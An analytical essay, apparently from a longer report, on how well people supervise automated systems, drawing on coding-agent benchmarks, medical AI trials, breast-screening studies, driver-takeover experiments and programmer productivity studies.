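Some newer benchmarks try to supply the reviewer's judgment that earlier ones lack. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built FrontierCode to test whether a project's maintainer would merge an agent's change. For the first version, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the criteria for judging the work. Some of these are "blockers", which a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A change that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted score on all the criteria.

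The October 2026 version has larger tasks and stricter criteria. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score combines how often an agent avoids every blocker with how well it does on those tasks, so 49.1% is not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. An agent that avoids every blocker on 60% of the tasks and averages 80% on those would score 48%, and so would one that avoids them on half the tasks and averages 96%. The first agent would have more changes accepted, but their average quality would be lower.

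FrontierCode also removes help that other benchmarks include in their instructions. Cognition cites a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task in which the agent has to write a faster version of part of a software library. The instructions specify which version to match, which odd cases to preserve, which features to leave out and how fast the result must be. A user who can write all that has already done much of a supervisor's work. In FrontierCode the agent has to infer more. For example, the prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in another part and a careful developer would fix both.

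However, FrontierCode's standard may be stricter than everyday practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and Cognition says its reviews often found subtle faults in the accepted versions. The maintainers in METR's study likewise rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged. A low score on FrontierCode therefore shows that an agent's work falls short of what careful maintainers want, but busy maintainers might still accept some of it.

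*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures AI agents by a client's standard. It gives them real freelance projects that somebody once paid for and reports the share of results judged at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been very fast, but most projects still fall short of this demanding standard. Freelancers can usually show the client a draft first, so brief feedback might have fixed some of the agents' failures.

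An employer's standard can be even harder to meet. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### What feedback would add

A stricter grader fixes only one of the two omissions. None of these benchmarks runs the same agent twice, once alone and once with a person's comments, so they don't measure how much the comments would help. METR's study could measure this if it returned each rejected change to the agent with the maintainer's comments and counted how many passed a second review. Feng and colleagues sketch a method for assigning autonomy levels in which a tester adds human help until the agent passes, and this would produce similar data.

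Such a test would need a control, because an agent can succeed on a second attempt by luck. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, two attempts without feedback would succeed 75% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because some tasks are consistently easy or hard for the agent. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the chance on the mixed tasks is one half, a second attempt raises the overall success rate only from 50% to about 58%. Any increase beyond that would be the effect of the comments. That effect would still depend on who wrote them, which is one reason benchmark builders prefer to leave people out.

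An unaided score is the right kind of evidence for someone who intends to remove the supervisor, as long as the tasks resemble the job and the grader applies the standard the job requires. It also allows a fair comparison of models working alone, but it can't show which will do best with a supervisor. Suppose Agent A completes 40% of its tasks alone and Agent B completes 50%. A's failures are mostly small faults that it corrects when a reviewer points them out, and one round of comments brings it to 80%. B's failures come from misunderstanding the problem, and one round brings it only to 60%. If a company that reviews its agent's work chose B for the higher benchmark score, it would have twice as many unfinished tasks after review as it would with A.

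## Medical trials that compare AI alone, people alone and both together

Medical researchers have run the comparison that coding benchmarks lack. In the most informative trials, one group of people does a task with an AI system, a second group does it without, and the researchers also run the system by itself on the same cases. The software, the cases and the scoring stay fixed while the person's role changes. Assigning people to the groups at random also makes it unlikely that one group is better at the task to begin with.

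Suppose doctors score 60% without an AI system and 75% with it, and the system alone scores 90%. The system is worth giving to the doctors because it raises their score by 15 points. But doctors using the system still score 15 points lower than the system alone, and researchers who never tested the system alone would see only the improvement.

### Chatbots for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group,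 whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted health website.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right course of action about as often as the control group but named a relevant condition less often. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the models' users did, about 47% of the control group did.

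The transcripts help show where accuracy was lost. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, compared with 95% when the models worked alone. Users had often left out something important. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Even when a model had mentioned a relevant condition, users often didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and users listed 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

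The models made mistakes too. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Some users did steer a conversation away from a model's mistake.

The models reached 94.9% on their own, but only after doctors had picked out the facts of the case and written them down, which is help that a patient at home doesn't have. Bean and colleagues point out that in a consultation the doctor asks for this information, because patients may not know which symptoms matter. The scoring may also account for part of the gap, since an answer needed only one relevant condition to count as correct and a longer list is more likely to include one.

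Bean and colleagues also tried two substitutes for human participants. The first was 236 exam questions about the same conditions. Across the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the models' exam scores were higher than their users' scores on conditions in all 30 and on the course of action in 26. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam while its users scored below 20%. The second substitute was a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their results on conditions were unrelated to people's results on the same scenarios. Evaluators therefore can't yet measure supervised performance by simulating the person, at least with models of that generation.

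The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models and human users. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Five models averaged 63.6% on exam-style questions and 70.1% on messages worded as a patient might write them. This suggests that exam formats can understate how well a model would advise a patient, but no patients took part, so the study didn't test what people would do with the advice. Newer models may also be better at asking for missing symptoms, which would reduce the first of the two losses more than the second.

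In a summary for the public, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off using online searches" or their own judgement. That fits the trial's results on identifying conditions, but the trial found no significant difference in choosing a course of action, which matters more to a sick person.

### Doctors with a language model

Doctors should be better than the public at describing a case and judging the answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this in late 2023 with 50 US physicians and GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. Graders, who didn't know which group each answer came from, gave points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each, and for sensible next steps.

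The median score was 74% for physicians with their usual resources and 76% for those who also had GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The difference between the two groups of physicians could easily be due to chance, as the confidence interval ran from 4 points worse with GPT-4 to 8 points better. GPT-4's lead over the physicians without it was statistically significant, but the estimate was imprecise (2 to 30 points) because the model was run on only six cases, three times each.

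The "AI alone" condition again included human work. The researchers had refined the prompt over several attempts, and a physician entered it along with the complete case. The physicians in the trial wrote their own prompts, and more than half had never used a language model or used one less than once a month. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting, or ready-made prompts built into hospital software, might close some of the gap.

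Doctors may also have seen the right answer and rejected it. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes a well-documented tendency, strongest among highly trained experts, to override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. Goh and colleagues' scores can't distinguish poor prompts from rejected advice, which need different remedies.

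Later trials have been more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks, and others that suggest larger benefits when doctors have had training in AI or when the model is part of a collaborative workflow. The gain can be very large for people who know little about the problem. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for 34 students without one. For one rare disease, 85% of the students with a model chose the correct diagnosis and none of those without one did. Students who have no answer of their own have little reason to reject a good one, but the same readiness to accept advice is dangerous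 when the advice is wrong.

### When the advice is wrong

NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial in which 44 physicians assessed six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group's suggestions were free of errors, while the other's contained clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. The second group did significantly worse, although all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the comparison probably understates the effect of the errors on those who did.

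Because the comparison group had good advice, the trial doesn't show whether bad advice is worse than none. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals suggests that it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds), while incorrect advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

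These are cases of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to overlook what it fails to flag. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of the effect from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

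| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is a catch rate. The middle column shows that radiologists also turned correct suggestions into wrong ratings, about one time in five. These are the errors that a supervisor adds. A person who decides after seeing the system's answer improves on it only if

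system error rate × catch rate > (1 − system error rate) × share of correct outputs the person spoils

The imaginary system was wrong on 30% of the 40 mammograms. If the percentages in the table held for all 40, very experienced radiologists would have been right about 71% of the time, roughly the same as the system's 70%, and inexperienced ones about 62%. At these rates, very experienced radiologists would be more accurate than the system alone only if it were wrong more than 28% of the time, and inexperienced ones only if it were wrong more than half the time.

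That calculation is too pessimistic for a real system. Radiologists would probably accept more suggestions from a system with a better record, so they would spoil fewer correct ones and catch fewer wrong ones. Experts also disagree about suspicion ratings, so some ratings counted as spoiled may have been reasonable. But the inequality does explain why the same doctor can improve a weak system's results and worsen a strong one's. As the system's error rate falls, the doctor has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil.

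Telling doctors to trust AI more, or less, isn't much of a solution. More trust would have helped if Goh and colleagues' physicians were rejecting good advice, but it would have hurt in Dratsch's experiment. Doctors need to be better at telling good advice from bad, and experience seems to help somewhat. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining the AI's decisions doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations.

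### One mammography system under four regimes

Breast screening offers a better test because the patients are real and hospitals already follow a fixed procedure. In Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital that added an AI system as a third reader of mammograms from 55,581 women. No reader saw another's opinion at first, and any case flagged by at least one of them went to discussion. Because all three read the same mammograms, the researchers could work out what would have happened with any combination of readers.

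| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI as the only first reader | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First readings by radiologists | 111,162 | 55,581 | 0 | 111,162 |
| Women flagged for discussion | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
| Women recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 1,379 | 1,295 | 615 | 1,447 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |

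When the AI replaced one of the two radiologists, the hospital found 11 more cancers and recalled 73 fewer women. With the AI as the only first reader, the hospital would have found four fewer cancers than with two radiologists, a difference well within chance, and recalled about half as many women. Adding one radiologist to the AI therefore found 15 more cancers but increased the number of women without cancer who were recalled from 615 to 1,295. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many unnecessary recalls are acceptable for each additional cancer found.

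Dembrower and colleagues call the third regime "single reading by AI", but radiologists still supervised it. The AI flagged 3,162 women, and radiologists dismissed 2,301 of them in discussion. Recalling everyone the AI flagged would have meant nearly twice as many recalls as under two radiologists. The radiologists in the discussion could also see the AI's findings and knew when two colleagues had found nothing. Dembrower and colleagues think this made the radiologists more likely to dismiss cases that only the AI had flagged, which would make the AI look worse at finding cancer than it was.

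*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a discussion can remove. The study used past mammograms from 45,602 women in London's public screening service, with more than three years of follow-up to show which women later turned out to have cancer. In one version of the procedure, Google's AI replaced the second human reader. Pairs of readers then decided the cases that needed arbitration, the British equivalent of the Swedish discussion.

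Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in flagging cancers early. Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI together flagged 32% of the cancers that appeared between screenings and 34% of those found at the next screening, while two human readers flagged 15% and 13%. After arbitration, the figures were about 9% and 8% with the AI, and 6% and 5.5% without it. The arbiters overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recommended recalling a woman with cancer.

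The arbiters had reasons to overrule the AI. Arbitration in the AI version also spared roughly 3,900 women without cancer a recall, while about 117 women with cancer were not recalled, so it avoided around 33 unnecessary recalls for each cancer missed. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the cancer's location was known, the AI had correctly recommended a recall but had not marked the right place. The final result was about as accurate as with two human readers, and Warren and colleagues estimate that it took 40% less reading time, even though arbitrations rose by 53%.

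Neither study could show what happens to patients when radiologists know that an AI has already sorted the scans. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening in which one or two radiologists read each scan, depending on an AI risk score. The AI also marked suspicious findings for them. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, an increase of 29%, and AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports a 44% reduction in reading workload. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that in an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, 2.2% of the AI group were recalled, compared with 2.0% of the standard group. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both.

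Screening can find more cancers without missing fewer, since some of the extra ones might never have caused trouble. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the cancers that came to light between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so screening with AI was not meaningfully worse by the trial's standard, but the trial doesn't establish that AI prevented any of these cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

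MASAI is strong evidence for the regime it tested. It had no AI-only group, and it changed both the number of readers and what they saw, so it can't show which change helped.

The order in which people and AI give their opinions may explain much of the difference between these results. In ScreenTrustCAD, the first readers couldn't copy the AI's mistakes because they hadn't seen its answers. Two readers who make different mistakes will find more cancers than either alone, as long as somebody sorts out the extra false alarms. Dratsch's radiologists saw a suggestion first and often followed it. But MASAI's radiologists also saw the AI's marks and did well, so people don't have to judge independently of the AI to get good results. The quality of the advice matters too, and Dratsch's team chose the 30% error rate in its experiment.

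### Trial conditions and routine care

Trials differ from everyday care in ways that affect attention. Bean and colleagues' participants were neither ill nor frightened, and Goh and colleagues' physicians had an uninterrupted hour and were told to put quality ahead of finishing every case. Even in a working hospital, knowing about a study can change behaviour. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), a study of 10,889 women in Scotland, acknowledges that knowing about the study may have improved the radiologists' reading.

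That study compared 17 ways of using one AI system, but most were simulations based on readings radiologists had made under the normal procedure. The one that reduced reading the most would have cut it by 44% and missed one cancer that routine screening found. De Vries and colleagues point out that such simulations assume that a change in workload doesn't change how well people read. A radiologist who reads half as many scans might read each one more carefully. But she might tire faster if the AI has removed the easy ones, or become less alert if she expects it to catch what she misses.

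In the part of the study that ran live, when the AI recommended a recall and two radiologists had not, their colleagues took another look. They reviewed 1,345 such cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. Most reviews took less than 30 seconds. These quick reviews were enough to find extra cancers in a small study with motivated staff, but a reviewer who dismisses 96% of the AI's flags month after month has good reason to expect the next one to be false.

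A system's error rate can also change when it moves to a new hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's system at 12 British sites, where the scans differed enough from earlier ones that the threshold for recommending a recall needed adjusting. After such a shift, the AI's error rate and the radiologists' catch rate from an earlier trial may no longer hold.

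Researchers can avoid some of these problems by running trials in ordinary clinics and counting harm to patients, but they usually then can't test AI alone. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports such a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2025. The researchers randomly gave 52 clinical officers, who treat patients there, a language model inside their records software, while 51 others used the software without it. Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinician had the model and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that any benefit was probably modest. Treatment rarely failed even without the model, so better advice could have changed the outcome for only a few patients, and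 a large improvement on difficult test cases might barely affect a clinic's results.

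## Experiments on drivers and programmers who supervise automation

The doctors in those trials were given an answer to judge. A driver in a level 2 car has to watch the road constantly for a mistake that may not come for weeks, then react within seconds. A programmer who reviews an AI system's code has far more time, but also far more to check. Experiments on both groups test whether people can supervise as closely as the system requires, and how much time and effort that takes.

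### How long a driver needs

Researchers usually measure takeover time from when a car signals the driver to take over until the driver deliberately steers or brakes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers, mostly ones that the car requests. The average takeover time across studies is 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 75 metres. Averages in individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because traffic differs. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

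Average response time is a poor basis for deciding how early a car should warn its driver to take over, because most drivers respond quickly and a few take much longer. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a study in which non-urgent takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. But drivers may dismiss very early warnings as false alarms. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need and add a margin.

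Level 2 drivers often get no warning that they need to take over, but they often step in before the system switches off. Wang and Zhou collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads and analysed 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another car. When these drivers braked or steered, they started before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases.

Taking over did not immediately end the danger. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off, and in 78.5% of these it came nearer to a collision in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. Some of this is unavoidable, because the car keeps closing until the brakes take effect, but it means takeover time understates how long a driver needs to make the car safe. The recordings also can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because they leave out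 hazards the driver never noticed.

### Failures without a warning

Experimenters have to create an error themselves to measure how often people catch it. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues did this in a driving simulator in Munich for *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026). Forty-five people each made five 25-minute city commutes over about two weeks in a car that steered, braked and accelerated by itself. The experimenters reminded them before every drive to monitor the car, but also asked them to make the journey as comfortable as possible, and left a tablet with videos and a quiz within reach.

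About 19 minutes into the last drive, the car's automation failed silently. It stayed on and gave no warning, but did not respond to a construction barrier in its lane or to a 10 km/h sign 50 metres before the barrier. At 30 km/h, a driver passing the sign had 5.79 seconds to act, about twice the average takeover time in Liang and colleagues' review. The car had signalled for help five times in every drive for 23 of the drivers, for example at difficult left turns, and never for the other 22.

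| | Car had never asked for help | Car had often asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Acted before the sign | 3 | 8 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

If avoiding a collision counts as a catch, 42 of the 45 drivers caught the hazard, a catch rate of 93%. With so few drivers, the true rate could be from about 82% to 99%. If a catch also requires a margin of at least 1.5 seconds, the rate falls to 73%. This was an easy hazard, since the barrier stood still in plain view and Nkusi and colleagues considered it controllable for an attentive driver. But nobody in the study drove the route by hand, so the results don't show how many people would have hit the barrier without the automation.

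Drivers who had received frequent requests for help from their car trusted it less and reacted faster when it failed. A little less trust seems to have been useful here, although Bainbridge had objected to making a computer fail on purpose because operators would stop trusting it. The evidence is only suggestive because Nkusi and colleagues ran the two versions months apart and didn't randomly assign people to them.

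Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, cite an experiment in which drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually. In another, drivers who were busy with something else responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more often.

Wang, He and colleagues tested a possible remedy on 48 drivers in a simulator. A display on the windscreen drew boxes around the objects the car had detected, showed the path it planned to take, or did both. If the planned path ran through a pedestrian with no box, the driver could tell that the car had not detected the pedestrian. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, and the researchers linked this awareness to better takeovers. In terms of signal detection theory, such a display should improve sensitivity. However, each driver encountered six silent failures, and a driver who has just seen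 two or three has good reason to watch for the next.

### Attention over a month

Simulator studies are short, and drivers may need weeks to get used to a system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to observe volunteers who drove a car with partial automation for a month. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), ten people drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a level 2 system. After a month with the system they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. (These are corrected figures, which IIHS added after finding errors in how the researchers had coded the video.)

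IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a larger study of 29 Volvo drivers in three groups, each with a different version of the software. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. In two groups, distraction increased during the second half of the month. The third group, which had updated attention reminders, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. This doesn't prove that the new reminders failed, because the researchers had recruited only frequent highway drivers for that group. The groups were also very small, with nine or ten drivers each, according to *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*.

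The drivers chose when to use Pilot Assist, and some may have switched it on because they wanted to look at their phones. If so, automation didn't cause all the extra distraction. But the cause hardly matters for judging how well people supervise the system, because either way drivers are less attentive when the car is steering itself.

### Whether monitoring the driver helps

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. A second study in the 2024 IIHS article followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove just over 12,000 miles using Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 system. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no hands, Autopilot showed a reminder, then sounded increasingly urgent alarms, and finally stopped the car and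 locked the driver out for the rest of the trip.

The drivers received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles, and usually responded within three seconds. Only 72 escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, concluded that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do.

The drivers also learned how the reminders worked. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers nudged the wheel to stop the alert and then let go again sooner. Around the time of the alerts, they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before, so the fall in escalations did not show that they were becoming more attentive. The sensor could also underestimate attention, as about half of the warnings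 went to people who already had a hand on the wheel.

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes measures something closer to attention. The one in the Munich simulator warned drivers who looked away for more than five seconds at a time or for ten seconds in any thirty, in line with a UN regulation and a European safety-rating protocol. Drivers looked away around 20% of the time in each of the five drives. Nkusi and colleagues think the monitoring may have kept this share from rising, but they had no unmonitored group to confirm it. Among drivers whose car never asked for help, long glances away from the road seemed to become more common, although the researchers didn't test this statistically.

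Those glances could be dangerous without breaking the rules. A driver who looked away for five seconds on passing the 10 km/h sign would have had 0.79 seconds left before hitting the barrier. Nkusi and colleagues suggest that monitors also count glances longer than about a second and take into account the driver's behaviour earlier in the trip.

In 2024 many cars on sale had weaker monitoring than the simulator. IIHS rated 14 partial automation systems, and none met all its requirements for monitoring the driver (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*). Ford's came close but didn't detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else. The Mercedes-Benz system had no camera to watch the driver.

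Steering design may also help. Some systems switch off when the driver turns the wheel, while others stay on when the driver makes small corrections. In a survey described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers whose cars allowed such corrections were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. This is weaker evidence than the video studies, because people don't always do what they say, and buyers of different cars may already have different habits.

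### Programmers' speed with AI tools

For programmers, the main burden of supervision is time. METR's 2025 trial measured whether AI tools saved time once developers had checked and corrected the results. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

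The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. By the earlier formula for review time, such a low acceptance rate leaves little room to save time. These were demanding supervisors working on code they knew well, so the result doesn't show that AI slows down beginners or people who check less. But the developers also believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. That error matters more widely because people decide whether a tool is worth supervising partly by how much time they think it saves.

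METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues report the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026).

| | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
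| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second trial suggests a speed-up, but both of its intervals include no change. A more serious problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20, and another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made the problem worse.

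A trial can miss a large effect if developers leave some tasks out. Suppose that AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and that all the tasks would take equally long by hand. AI then saves 25% of the total time, but the trial will find no saving if the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up. Becker and colleagues therefore think that AI probably speeds developers up by more than their estimates suggest, but they consider the data very weak evidence of how much more. Timing was also unreliable because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

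*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, examines why METR's overall estimate was a speed-up of only 6%. It finds speed-ups from 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. One calculation gives 20%, but it deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large speed-up and is not meant as a best guess.

METR has no reliable estimate of how much current AI tools speed developers up compared with working without them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

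The newest experiment avoids the problem of refusals by giving everybody AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Since everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back tasks that suited AI best. But the pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model speeds people up. A script's running time is also easy to measure, so the task may need less careful checking than most programming does.

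A programmer's colleagues do some of the checking. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses work records from 718 firms to compare changes in firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Coding productivity rose, but review became a bottleneck, so the firms' output didn't rise to match. The study covers far more programmers than METR's trials and includes work that a developer's own timesheet can miss, but it isn't a randomised experiment.

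### Finding security holes in AI-written code

Review is worthwhile only if reviewers find the faults that matter. Security holes are hard to find because a program can do everything its user asked and still let an attacker in. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites a benchmark in which attackers could exploit roughly half of the AI-written server programs that worked correctly.

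*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) examined how programmers dealt with security problems in 14 coding sessions with an AI assistant. Only two participants caught problems that nobody had pointed out. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

This gives a catch rate of 14%, which is the share of participants who found something, not the share of holes found. With only 14 participants, the true figure could be anywhere between 2% and 43%. Nobody told the participants to look for security holes. A security specialist, or the same programmers with a checklist, would probably find more.

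One of the two successful participants read the code for updating a user's profile and saw that it accepted the user ID sent with the request without checking it, so anyone could change someone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were any more security concerns, and it pointed out the risk of attacks that overload a server. Asking takes only seconds, but a model that misses a danger when writing code may also miss it when reviewing the code.

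Programmers can misjudge the security of their code as badly as they misjudge their speed. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* describes a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. Today's models are much better than the one in that experiment. If they leave fewer vulnerabilities, users are safer even if they catch the same share of them, but users may also become more confident and see less reason to check.

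### Seconds for drivers, hours for programmers

A driver supervising automation has seconds to notice an error and can't undo a crash. A programmer can run more tests, ask a colleague to look at the code the next morning, or restore the previous version if something breaks. A company can therefore catch a larger share of coding errors by paying for more review, but a carmaker can't give the driver more time once a pedestrian has stepped into the road. The carmaker has to make the error visible earlier or design the car to handle it.

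Restoring the old version helps only after someone has noticed the fault. If attackers use the hole in the profile code to steal customers' data, removing the code won't bring the data back. This makes the fault more like a car crash than a broken button, even though the programmer had hours to find it.

Careful supervision also makes automation less attractive. A driver who watches the road as closely as before gets less of the rest the system seems to offer, and a programmer who examines every line may save no time. Both so have a reason to supervise less closely than they should, and experiments may not reproduce that temptation accurately.

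The simulator drivers in Munich couldn't get hurt, which may have made them careless. But they knew that the fifth drive was their last. Those whose car had never asked for help seemed to take fewer long glances away from the road on that drive than on the fourth, perhaps because they expected something to happen. Programmers in a coding study won't be held responsible if a real company is hacked, so they may look for security holes less carefully than they would at work. Participants paid by the hour are under less pressure to finish quickly, so they might check more than they normally would. None of the driving studies followed people for more than a month, so they can't show how closely drivers watch the road after years with the same car.

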